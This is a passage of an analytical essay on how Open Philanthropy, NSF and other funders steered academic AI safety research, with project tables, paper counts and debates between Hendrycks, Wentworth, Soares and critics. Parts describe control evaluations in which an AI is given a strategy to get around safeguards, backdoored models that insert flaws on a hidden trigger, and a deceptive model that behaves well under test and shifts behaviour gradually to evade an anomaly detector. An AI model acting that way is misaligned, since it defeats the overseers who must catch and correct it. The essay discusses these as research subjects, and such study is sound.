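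The best sign of influence in the debate experiments is their design, which Michael and colleagues describe as a variant of "sandwiching". In sandwiching, researchers test a method of supervision on people who know less than an expert, then compare the results with what the expert knows. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in a 2021 essay, the same year she wrote the call's direction on human feedback. Bowman had also helped test it in 2022 with a large group that included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Cotra's essay was free to read, so the New York researchers could have picked up her idea without a grant.

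Kang is the professor most likely to have changed direction because of the funding. His successive subjects matched what Open Philanthropy wanted at the time, and it funded his work on each. Tatsunori Hashimoto's grants similarly went from truthful AI to tests of AI agents. However, the whole field was moving from small models to language models and then to agents during these years, so a good researcher might have made the same changes with other funding.

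### What it costs to change a scientist's mind

Economists have studied other funders that tried to attract researchers to chosen topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of its medical research through open competitions but also sets aside money for particular topics. A call for proposals on one of these topics typically offered $2 million to $3 million.

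Myers needed a measure of how far a scientist would have to move. He used an algorithm that compares the text of a call with the scientist's earlier publications. It gives each topic *j* in a document a weight, and the similarity of documents *a* and *b* is the sum of the products:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ⱼ,ₐ × *w*ⱼ,ᵦ.

A topic's weight rises with how often it appears in the document and falls with how common it is elsewhere. Two papers that both repeatedly mention a rare virus therefore score much higher than two that both mention "patients".

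He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. If a scientist applies to a call further from her past work only when it offers much more money than a closer one, her choice shows how strongly she prefers to stay near that work. He compared many such decisions, allowing for how many rivals each applicant could expect, to estimate how much extra money it takes to draw scientists a given distance from their past work.

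Myers estimates that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an abstract of his working paper reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). He calls a shift of that size a "qualitatively small difference". His appendix gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her easier next project might be a dengue vaccine in the same animals, while a project one standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine, also in monkeys, against a virus related to HIV.

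Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change what they study by 30 per cent, a change that is common in the data. He attributes the cost to years of specialised training and to equipment. In biomedicine, a single instrument often costs more than $100,000.

By Myers's figures, even the largest grant from the 2021 call would barely change the direction of a medical researcher's work, so the applicants were likely to be people already working close to the topic. The recipients' earlier papers suggest that they were.

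Machine-learning researchers are probably cheaper to redirect. A professor who switches from images to text can use the same computers and many of the same methods, and she can assign the new subject to one student while continuing her old work. Language models were also becoming the most exciting subject in the field, which made the move less risky professionally. PhD students should be cheaper still to redirect, since they have less to abandon. Nobody has made an estimate like Myers's for machine learning, and his dollar figures shouldn't be carried over directly.

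### Would they have done it anyway?

A funder can also benefit from its grants without changing anyone's research subject. To isolate the effect of a grant, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the research the NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four or five years. He also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for their extra cost.

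A grant can change what a researcher studies or pay for more of the work they already do. Bau's grant probably didn't make him interested in how neural networks work internally, but it may have paid for students who produced more papers on the subject. That helps a funder who thinks too few people study interpretability. It is less useful to one who hopes to change what other machine-learning researchers study, and a two-year grant is a weak way to make either effect last.

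A Swedish study found less encouraging evidence about the effect of winning a grant. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, examined 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how closely each applicant's publications resembled the text of the call, and matched applicants with similar scientists who hadn't applied. They compared how much each group's research changed after the call.

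Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners didn't move measurably faster than losers. Differences in how much the two groups published couldn't explain this. Mancuso and Broström had expected that writing a proposal would give researchers new ideas and collaborators, which they would keep even if they lost and might use in work funded by someone else. If that is right, a call for proposals also influences researchers it doesn't fund, and a funder who looks only at winners will miss part of its effect.

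Applicants may instead have already been turning towards the topic, and would have continued without any call. Matching scientists on their past publications can't fully rule this out, because a plan to change direction doesn't appear in print until later. The Swedish result also doesn't prove that grants have no effect on direction, only that any difference between winners and losers was too small or too variable to detect across 21 calls. Myers did find a difference in the United States.

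Both studies suggest a comparison that is missing for Open Philanthropy's grants, between recipients and rejected applicants. Some professors must have applied in January 2022 and been turned down, but only Open Philanthropy knows who they are. If half of them now work on interpretability or human feedback with other money, the 2021 call changed less than its list of recipients suggests.

Recipients who join companies make the effect still harder to judge. Bowman listed both New York University and Anthropic as his affiliations when the debate experiment appeared in November 2023. At a company he could study stronger models than a university can afford, and he was still working on the subject that Open Philanthropy had funded. But the case for funding professors rested partly on the students they would train, and a professor who also works at a company has less time for students. Open Philanthropy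 doesn't appear to have published where its other recipients went, so it is unclear how common this is.

No funder appears to have published an evaluation of its grants to academics for AI safety. Open Philanthropy required progress reports from the winners of the 2021 call, so it must know much more than it has made public. Its later grants to Bau, Kang and Hashimoto suggest that staff were pleased with the work reported. They don't show whether the first grants changed what the recipients worked on, because a professor can earn a second grant with excellent work that she would have done without the first.

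## Did recruiting academics move funded topics toward mainstream machine learning?

Most of the professors whose work can be compared before and after the 2021 call kept working on the same subjects, but the funders may have changed what they funded. A funder that sets out to pay for alignment research, and then spends years talking to specialists in image classifiers, could end up paying for better image classifiers. Showing that this happened would require evidence that the funded topics changed after the academics arrived, that they moved toward what machine-learning researchers already studied, and that the academics caused the change. Causation is the hardest to show, because a funder can choose a mainstream topic for its own reasons and then look for professors who work on it.

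There is no clean starting point either, because by 2018 Open Philanthropy was already funding machine-learning professors to work on both alignment and mainstream subjects. In 2017 it recommended $1,337,600 over four years for research on safety and alignment by Percy Liang and three graduate students at Stanford. That October it gave Berkeley $1,450,016 for a four-year project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan on robots with badly specified objectives, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. For example, a robot that earns points for a clear table might sweep the plates onto the floor. In 2018, Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar received $1,145,000 to study how generative models could help with robustness and interpretability, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*.

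Levine and Dragan were also free to adjust their focus during the grant. If academics moved funded work toward familiar subjects, they could have done so most easily under flexible grants like this one, and the funder's description would still give the original topic.

### Sorting 65 projects

The table below sorts 65 projects by subject, using the funders' short descriptions and, for the later National Science Foundation (NSF) projects, the investigators' own. For the 2021 call, each named recipient counts as one project.

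- Reliability means keeping a system within its specification when inputs are hostile, data are unusual or conditions are uncertain. It includes verification and safe control.
- Goals and oversight means getting a system to pursue what people want or to report truthfully, or helping people judge its work.
- Interpretability is a separate group, even when its purpose is to check a model's goals.
- Open or mixed covers grants with several subjects, or with none in particular.

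A project's subject depends on what the researchers planned to do, regardless of the benefits the funder expected. Its justification is the reason the funder gave, or required applicants to give, for that kind of project. A sentence that the funder attached to every grant in a focus area doesn't count as a justification.

| Program | Projects | Reliability | Goals and oversight | Interpretability | Open or mixed | Main justification |
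|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grants, 2017–2019 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Varied |
| Direct grants, around 2021 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | "AI safety", mostly unexplained |
| 2021 call | 24 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 3 | Catastrophic risk, argued by each applicant |
| NSF, first round | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reliability of present systems |
| NSF, probable second round | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Reliability of present systems |
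| 2025 call, known university awards | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Misbehaving AI models, explained in the call |

The first row consists of the three grants above, a small gift to Stanford for security research, and Jacob Steinhardt's grant at Berkeley. The second contains the twelve robustness grants, David Krueger's general grant at Cambridge, and a further $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for Liang's work on "AI safety and alignment". Robustness accounts for about 75 per cent of the money in that row. The last row contains only Huan Sun's two grants at Ohio State, so it provides almost no evidence about the 2025 call as a whole.

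Two projects in this table were difficult to classify. NSF described a project at UCLA and Illinois as a way to assess AI programs under various scenarios and give assurance about their behaviour. NSF also expected the work to "align AI systems with human values and societal norms", but that is a hoped-for benefit, so the project counts as reliability. Harvard's project is more borderline because its purpose was to ensure that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour. It counts as reliability because the researchers planned checks and fail-safes with mathematical assurances. Moving both projects to goals and oversight would reduce the number of reliability projects in the first NSF round from eleven to nine.

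The other difficulty is how to code the justification for the robustness grants. Open Philanthropy called Aleksander Madry's research at MIT "a means to improve AI safety" and said it fell within the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. If belonging to that focus area counted as a justification, all twelve grants would be coded as framed around existential risk, but so would every other grant in the area.

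Open Philanthropy had come closer to an explanation in 2018, when it gave Stanford $100,000 for security research by Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. It reasoned that studying how models perform in the worst case was a promising way to ensure that they were "doing the right thing" in general. That goal could apply to a medical classifier or to a future system capable of seizing power.

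### Which way did the topics move?

Open Philanthropy's grants don't show a steady drift toward mainstream machine learning. Robustness dominated its direct grants around 2021, but none of the 24 named recipients of a later call for proposals is listed under robustness. If academics were moving the funder toward familiar subjects, one would expect the robustness grants to come later.

The comparison makes the call look somewhat better than it should. Open Philanthropy sorted its winners under its own research directions, which did not include robustness, so a professor who spent the money on making a language model resist misleading questions could appear under truthful AI. The table is therefore better evidence of what Open Philanthropy asked for than of what the professors did.

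The NSF program's topics also moved toward alignment. All eleven projects in its first round concern reliability, compared with four of the nine that probably make up the second. If the 15 reliability projects had been split between the rounds at random, they would have filled the first round less than one time in 100. But the coding of the Harvard and UCLA projects is debatable. If both are recoded, a first round tilted at least as far toward reliability as the recoded one would occur by chance about one time in ten, which is only weak evidence of a shift.

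### Who decided what counted?

The largest contrast in the table is between the 2021 call and the first NSF round. Academics won the money in both, so their involvement alone can't explain the difference. The two also had different rules, and different people applied those rules.

NSF funded a University of Virginia project on stress tests for self-driving cars. NSF required teams to say precisely what "safe" means and measure it, which is easy for a team that works on collisions.

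Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, a PhD student with the same idea would have needed a plan linking it to existential risk. In the 2021 call, an applicant would have had to link it to one of Open Philanthropy's four failures or to power-seeking AI. The applicant might have argued that a car that skilfully pursues the wrong objective is a small example of competent misgeneralization, and staff would have judged whether that argument was convincing.

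A project on deception would have had the opposite difficulty. The subject was allowed, since NSF was interested in systems that competently achieve unintended objectives. But the applicant would have had to state an end-to-end safety property precisely enough to test, such as "the car stays two metres from pedestrians". "The model does not hide its intentions from its overseers" is much harder to measure, because a successful deceiver would pass many of the obvious tests.

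NSF's definition of success also favoured systems that people could already build. It would consider the program successful if developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Researchers could meet that standard with a robot, without showing that their method would work on a system more capable than its designers.

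Peer review probably strengthened this tendency. NSF says its program officers choose reviewers who are experts "in the particular fields represented by the proposal". Applicants may also suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid. A control theorist's proposal therefore goes largely to people who understand control theory. They may reject a poor proposal, but they are unlikely to reject one on the grounds that control theory is the wrong approach to advanced AI. As a result, a field that submits many good applications will tend to have them reviewed by people sympathetic to its approach.

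Open Philanthropy's funding through NSF is the strongest evidence that recruiting academics moved funded topics toward mainstream machine learning. NSF relied on academic reviewers, and the money went to mainstream subjects, whereas the money Open Philanthropy's own staff allocated in 2022 went to alignment. However, NSF had published the exclusions and the required proposal sections before any professor applied, so Open Philanthropy's own decision to work through NSF may have mattered most.

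Open Philanthropy's staff selected the robustness grants without a federal panel and still chose mainstream topics. This suggests that who makes the decisions doesn't fully explain why funders favour established research.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had partly replaced the written argument with technical requirements. One of its favourite areas was control evaluations, which test whether people could stop an AI that was secretly trying to sabotage them. For these, it required tasks that resembled valuable work but gave the AI a chance to cause harm. One team would design safeguards, and another would give the AI a strategy for getting around them. Once the second team had caused harm or been caught, the researchers could measure how well the safeguards worked.

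A security specialist could design this experiment without believing that AI will ever betray its developers. The 2025 rules resemble NSF's in that respect, since both turn a worry into something measurable. But Open Philanthropy built its own worry into the experiment, while NSF let applicants define "safe".

### Did the funder choose its topics first?

Recruiting academics did move funded topics toward mainstream machine learning in the 2021 call. Open Philanthropy was already unlikely to add or remove research directions when it asked for comments on a draft. Applicants arrived too late to choose the directions, but they could reinterpret them, and some probably did.

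This doesn't rule out all academic influence, because Steinhardt, who wrote the direction on measuring risks, was a professor already funded by Open Philanthropy. His field might have led him to favour robustness benchmarks, but he criticised the existing ones. He is only one professor, but he was pushing the topic away from mainstream machine learning.

The 2025 call offers better evidence that academics influenced which topics were funded. Half of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas in the call were in adversarial machine learning, and it cited work by researchers it had once supported as students. They included Maksym Andriushchenko and Tramèr, whose cited work was on models that attackers have corrupted. Seven years after the gift to his supervisor's laboratory, Open Philanthropy was using Tramèr's research to help define what it wanted from other people.

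But Open Philanthropy had changed the research questions. For example, it was interested in backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it encounters a hidden trigger. A model might write secure code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then start adding flaws. A security researcher would naturally study an attacker who slips bad examples into the training data. Open Philanthropy wanted studies in which the attacker has complete control of the model's weights, and gave lower priority to those in which the attacker could only tamper with human feedback. It justified this partly by the possibility that a model could become misaligned without any attacker, which the deliberately corrupted model is meant to simulate.

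Open Philanthropy treated adversarial training similarly. It was the standard defence when Open Philanthropy made the robustness grants, but by 2025 Open Philanthropy thought it generalised poorly in language models and made them less capable. It asked for alternatives, including searching a model's internal activity for states that trigger bad behaviour, without having to find an input that causes each state. Open Philanthropy had borrowed a lot from mainstream machine learning, but it still wanted the research for alignment reasons.

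### Staff and language models

The grantmakers' personal judgement is another plausible explanation. Catherine Olsson investigated most of the robustness grants, while Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the 2021 call. A change in who chose the grants could have changed the topics even if academics had no influence.

Beckstead complicates this explanation because he worked on both robustness and alignment. Open Philanthropy lists him with Olsson as an investigator of Wieland Brendel's robustness grant at Tübingen. He evidently didn't see the two areas as competing priorities. Olsson may still have wanted the robustness grants more than Beckstead did, since public descriptions don't record who argued for what.

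Language models made new kinds of experiments practical. A professor can't test whether lay people can supervise an AI's medical advice if no available AI gives passable medical advice. By late 2021, academics could experiment with usable language models, and Open Philanthropy had offered to pay for access to the larger ones. Fifteen of the 24 named winners were working on human feedback or truthful AI, the two directions the funder thought most likely to need such models.

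Only two of the eleven winning projects in the NSF program's first round concerned generative models, although the deadline was in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when machine-learning professors already knew about these systems. Language models therefore can't be the whole explanation. NSF's rules, or its reputation among specialists in robotics and control, must also have mattered. Applicants had eight more months to change subjects before the second deadline, which might account for some of the shift toward alignment.

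### Did machine learning come to alignment?

Mainstream machine learning was changing quickly, though this section has so far treated it as fixed. A funder that kept funding the same topics could have ended up in the mainstream because other researchers had taken up those topics. Several counts of safety papers help to test this, although they define safety too differently for their totals to be compared directly.

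In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "operate". They ended the search on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that were off the subject, lacked a clear safety motive or applied only to a narrow field, which left 383.

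They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as when a classifier fails because some of its training labels are wrong. Lack of monitoring came second, followed by badly specified systems and lack of control, which includes agents whose goals differ from people's preferences. The smallest group was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

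Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering work on safety. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons. Their evidence supports the claim that much mainstream safety research existed before the large NSF and philanthropic programs could have produced it.

The review is weaker evidence of the balance between the two kinds of research. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much alignment research first appears, a limitation they acknowledge. Schmidt Sciences, which also funds academic safety research, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the review.

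The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts far more papers as AI safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes research on making AI do its intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real conditions. Robustness, explainability, bias and alignment all count. Research that only improves accuracy usually does not, a rule similar to one of NSF's exclusions.

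To apply this definition, staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules that used keywords and other clues to guess whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. ETO combined these guesses to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and calls the resulting numbers estimates.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and found growth of 315 per cent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023 and found growth of 312 per cent. In both editions, safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. Under ETO's broad definition, safety research grew quickly because AI research as a whole did.

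A newer edition of ETO's *AI safety* reports that, from 2019 to 2024, safety articles with American authors grew by 66 per cent, those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent and those with Indian authors by 1,481 per cent. Most of the academics in the funding programs worked in the United States, so their grants can't have driven much of this growth directly. The editions shouldn't be joined into one series, because the American share fell from 30 per cent in one to 21 per cent in the next, and the count of American articles fell too, although the windows overlap by five years. ETO may have changed its data or methods in between.

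*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) addresses the question more directly because it defines safety more narrowly and covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the conferences where machine-learning professors most want to publish. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 accepted papers by their titles and abstracts. The classification separated safety, with a focus on advanced models and misalignment, from fairness, general reliability and ordinary improvements in capability.

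| Conference year | Safety papers among all those accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, 657 papers were on interpretability, 457 on training models to be aligned and 164 on scalable oversight. Machine learning had moved a long way toward the subjects of the 2021 call.

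Open Philanthropy had made the same change slightly earlier. It was funding work on robustness in 2021, and by that October it was also asking for work on interpretability and better human feedback. A conference paper often takes a year from first idea to publication, so work on the 2023 papers probably began in 2022. This timing suggests that Open Philanthropy moved before the field rather than following it, but the gap is small enough that both may have been responding to the same new models.

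In 2022, Open Philanthropy chose two dozen winners in its funding call, most of them professors, while the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers. Because the funder was so large relative to the field, it could have moved the field toward alignment, especially through students.

The acknowledgements suggest a more modest role later on. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available, or about 5 per cent. They credited the next most common philanthropic funder in 10. The share of safety papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder fell from 56 per cent in 2019 (five of nine) to 16 per cent in 2026 (150 of 954). This is more than the slight fall that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes, but the 2019 figure rests on only nine papers.

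These figures miss some connections. The study searched for a fixed list of organisations and estimates that it overlooked about a tenth of the affiliations. It also can't detect a professor who took up interpretability after reading a grantee's paper. But most of the growth came from people with no visible link to the safety funders. The companies' success with chatbots gave them their own reasons to care whether models follow instructions and resist misuse.

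They also took up some subjects more than others. The study found 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on control and five on deliberately building misaligned models to study. Papers outside these categories could still be relevant to the same problems, and much safety research is never presented at these conferences. Even so, conference research on the parts of alignment that resemble ordinary machine learning had grown much faster than research on the parts that depend on imagining a hostile AI. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was still asking for research that few mainstream academics were publishing.

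All these findings depend heavily on how safety research is defined. ETO's safety share stayed at about 2 per cent while the conference share rose steeply, partly because ETO counts as safety much of the reliability research that the conference study puts in other categories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that another classification, by Delaney and colleagues, covers only technical safety research done before AI systems are deployed.

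### What the comparison can't separate

The 65 projects give little support to the idea that academics steadily moved Open Philanthropy toward mainstream machine learning, but they can't rule out that academics had some influence. Each program had its own rules, staff and applicants, and the available models improved between programs. However carefully the projects are coded, there are too few programs and too many differences between them to determine how much each difference mattered.

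The table also includes only successful applicants. Perhaps most of the professors who applied in January 2022 proposed robustness, and Open Philanthropy's staff turned them down. Or perhaps almost nobody proposed it, because applicants had read the list of directions. The row would look the same in both cases, but in the first, academics would have been pushing hard for mainstream topics and the funder resisting.

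A different coder might also reach different totals, because most of the descriptions are only a sentence or two long. Steinhardt's flexible grant counts as mixed regardless of how he and his students spent the money. A grant for truthful AI would still count under goals and oversight if the professor used it to raise a model's score on an ordinary question-answering test.

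## Was working within mainstream machine learning a gain or a loss for safety?

Even if recruiting academics had clearly moved safety research toward mainstream machine learning, people would disagree about whether that was good. Some researchers want safety problems turned into measurable tasks that thousands of people can work on. Others think this rewards work that is easy to publish and neglects the most dangerous problems. A separate group of critics argues that the funders' idea of safety overlooks harms that AI already causes.

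### Turning safety into measurable tasks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is a research agenda for ordinary machine-learning researchers. Dan Hendrycks was a PhD student at Berkeley with an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and Open Philanthropy was also funding his co-author Jacob Steinhardt. The other two authors worked at Google and OpenAI.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" sorted safety problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks. For each, it suggested things researchers could build or measure within a few years. To study hidden behaviour, for example, one team could implant a backdoor in a model and another could try to find it. Because the first team knows where the backdoor is, it can score the second team's method before anyone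 encounters a model that hides its own intentions.

They also argued that safety methods need time as well as experts. A nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review, and its flaw went unnoticed for years. A safety method that researchers invent the month before they need it will not have had years of scrutiny.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author made the case more openly in a series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They thought machine learning had the best record of any field at solving technical AI problems, because its researchers break a distant goal into small experiments, measure progress and have to convince anonymous reviewers. The field can also absorb many more people than one built on theories about future superintelligence. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) added a guide for AI researchers on analysing existential risk.

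The best argument that working within mainstream machine learning was a loss for safety is that a large field with a clear measure of success can spend years on a narrow version of the problem. Much research on adversarial robustness allows an attacker only a small change *δ* to the input, with ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε* for some fixed limit *ε*. Real attackers don't have to stay within that limit. For example, someone trying to get a pirated film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture, which changes almost every pixel.

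Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned against focusing too heavily on any one simplification. Robustness research had many researchers and a clear metric to improve, and one paper in the area had more than 10,000 citations. Yet a year after that warning, Hendrycks wrote that no model had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple collection of handwritten digits.

This weakens the case for measurable tasks but doesn't refute it. Researchers had agreed on how to measure robustness, so everyone could see that progress was slow. A theory of alignment that makes no testable predictions can fail for just as long without anyone noticing.

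### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors used to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

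Wentworth argues that funders can easily see when a researcher makes progress on an easy problem, but not whether the work makes human extinction less likely. After many funding decisions made on this basis, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems, even if nobody was lazy or dishonest. He adds that many newcomers flinch when they meet a hard problem and see no way to start, then find a reason to work on something easier.

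Wentworth's example closely resembles the funded research. Samuel Bowman's group tested debate with Open Philanthropy's support and got a publishable difference in judges' accuracy. On Wentworth's account, a result like that would keep the research going whether or not debate will work on systems far more capable than people.

Wentworth blames effective altruism student clubs more than universities, because the clubs have drawn many undergraduates into alignment. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.) He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, which most of these recruits lack and a PhD in machine learning doesn't usually provide. But his argument about selection applies at least as well to university departments, where students need papers to get jobs.

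Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a more technical version of the complaint about neglected problems. In *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), he writes that almost nobody is working on the challenges he considers most central, such as how to aim a very capable AI at any chosen goal. In a follow-up, he describes a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* summarises Soares (2022) as arguing that this happens because the concepts a system learns in training won't extend smoothly to situations unlike its training. If he is right, years of encouraging results on present models could stop applying when people most need them.

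Reviewers disagreed sharply about Wentworth's post. One thought that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers sensibly prioritising problems they can solve. The same reviewer said he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people on a well-known safety training program. Another found much of the post insightful, including its account of streetlighting.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and he concedes that his selection model would look the same if the easy problems were the right ones. The model therefore explains why a field might work on the wrong problems but can't show that this one does. The history of language models also counts against him. Critics used to say that neural networks learned only the surface of language and that small improvements would never add up to understanding, yet those improvements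 produced very capable systems. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can release a mediocre chatbot and improve it later, whereas there might be no chance to fix a superhuman system after its first serious failure.

Wentworth's remedy is for physicists who take up alignment to form a community mostly separate from the current field, but working apart from critics can create its own problems, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. David Krueger, one of the professors Open Philanthropy funded, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues, and one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article also cites a warning that research on scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of scientists who, 50 years ago, read too much into apes' use of language.

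The Transformer article admits that peer review in computer science is slow and often bad. But a professor who wants a paper accepted must persuade some people who don't share her fears about AI, and safety research needs such readers. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, though the article criticizes the circle around it.

### Whose idea of safety?

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how one community came to define the subject. An epistemic culture is a group's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and how these ideas developed and spread through online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary of a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton's technology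 policy centre, CITP, members of this community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting voice in debates about AI.

A harsher criticism is that philanthropic money brought an existential-risk framing into universities and narrowed what academics mean by safety. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship rules are good evidence for this, since they exclude work to combat racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, unless it is part of a larger plan. Hendrycks and colleagues also left fairness and privacy out of their agenda, though they strongly supported research on both.

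Hendrycks later said that he and his coauthors had written the 2021 agenda for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A professor could therefore adopt the agenda without learning how much Hendrycks cared about extinction. The agenda gave real reasons for the research, so it didn't mislead her about what the research would do, but she had less opportunity to object to its larger purpose.

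In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a much simpler definition, under which a project is AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that it is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. It would count a study of unfair sentencing software as safety research just as much as a study of deceptive agents.

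Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the narrower idea back to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. On this view, the danger is in the machine, regardless of how anyone uses it. This view poorly fits the case of a man who stays in jail because a court trusted a faulty risk score, since the court's decision to use the software was a large part of the problem.

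A defender of the funders can answer that they narrowed only their own programs, not the whole field. Researchers who study discrimination can get money elsewhere, and they don't need the word "safety" to do their work. Open Philanthropy's funding also wasn't always tied to its own framing, since the program it funded with NSF was about the reliability of present systems. Tracing how an idea spread doesn't establish what it displaced. To show that the money did harm, critics would need to find researchers who dropped work on present harms to get it, or grants for such work that shrank as a result.

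The critics have a stronger case about the label "AI safety". A government that sets up a fund under that name will probably ask established safety experts what to pay for. If nearly all of those experts worry about extinction, the fund may do little for people given faulty risk scores, even though its name suggests it would help them.

### What would an anomaly detector do?

Out-of-distribution detection, also called anomaly detection, is a good test of these arguments because all sides can find some support in it. Hendrycks has worked on it for years, and NSF funded a project on it at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

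Suppose a hospital uses a model to diagnose photographs of skin. For each photograph *x*, the model gives a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to every diagnosis *y*. A simple detector looks only at the highest of these,

*s*(*x*) = max *p*(*y* | *x*),

and calls a doctor if *s*(*x*) falls below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a photograph that the model labels "harmless mole" with probability 0.97 goes through, while one with a highest probability of 0.41 goes to a doctor. The weakness is that models are often overconfident about things they have never seen. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that even detectors for large images couldn't reliably recognise unfamiliar random noise as strange.

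For present systems, a better detector is useful if it doesn't raise too many false alarms. If ten of 10,000 photographs show something absent from the model's training data, a detector that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,990 will raise about 500 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be genuine, and doctors using the detector would soon start ignoring the alarms.

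A model that behaves well only during tests is much harder to catch. Volkswagen built cars that recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it ended. An inspector who had seen the cars only in the laboratory would have found nothing unusual in the next test. Similarly, a detector that learns what is normal from a deceptive model's tests will pass that model in later tests.

The alarm could still sound after release, when the model begins to act differently. Hendrycks lists the criticism that by then the model may be nearly impossible to stop. An alarm that sounded while the company could still switch the model off would be very useful, but a capable model might learn to change its behaviour too gradually to trigger it.

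Soares's argument also implies that an AI that invents new technologies will constantly face situations unlike its training, so a detector would either raise alarms all the time or have to ignore most kinds of novelty. And it can't show whether the system still has the right goal. This research might help against the danger Wentworth and Soares fear most, but only as one layer of protection.

Whether anomaly detection helps people whom AI harms today depends on why the model is wrong. If the hospital's training photographs mostly show pale skin, the detector might flag a darker-skinned patient as unusual and refer her to a doctor. That is better than a confident mistake, though she may wait longer than other patients. The detector does not help a man whose data look ordinary. If police have searched his neighbourhood far more than others for 20 years, the records will contain thousands of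 people like him, and the model will give him an unfair score that the detector does not flag. Anomaly detection can also be used against people, and Hendrycks acknowledges that improving it could make totalitarian rule more feasible.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

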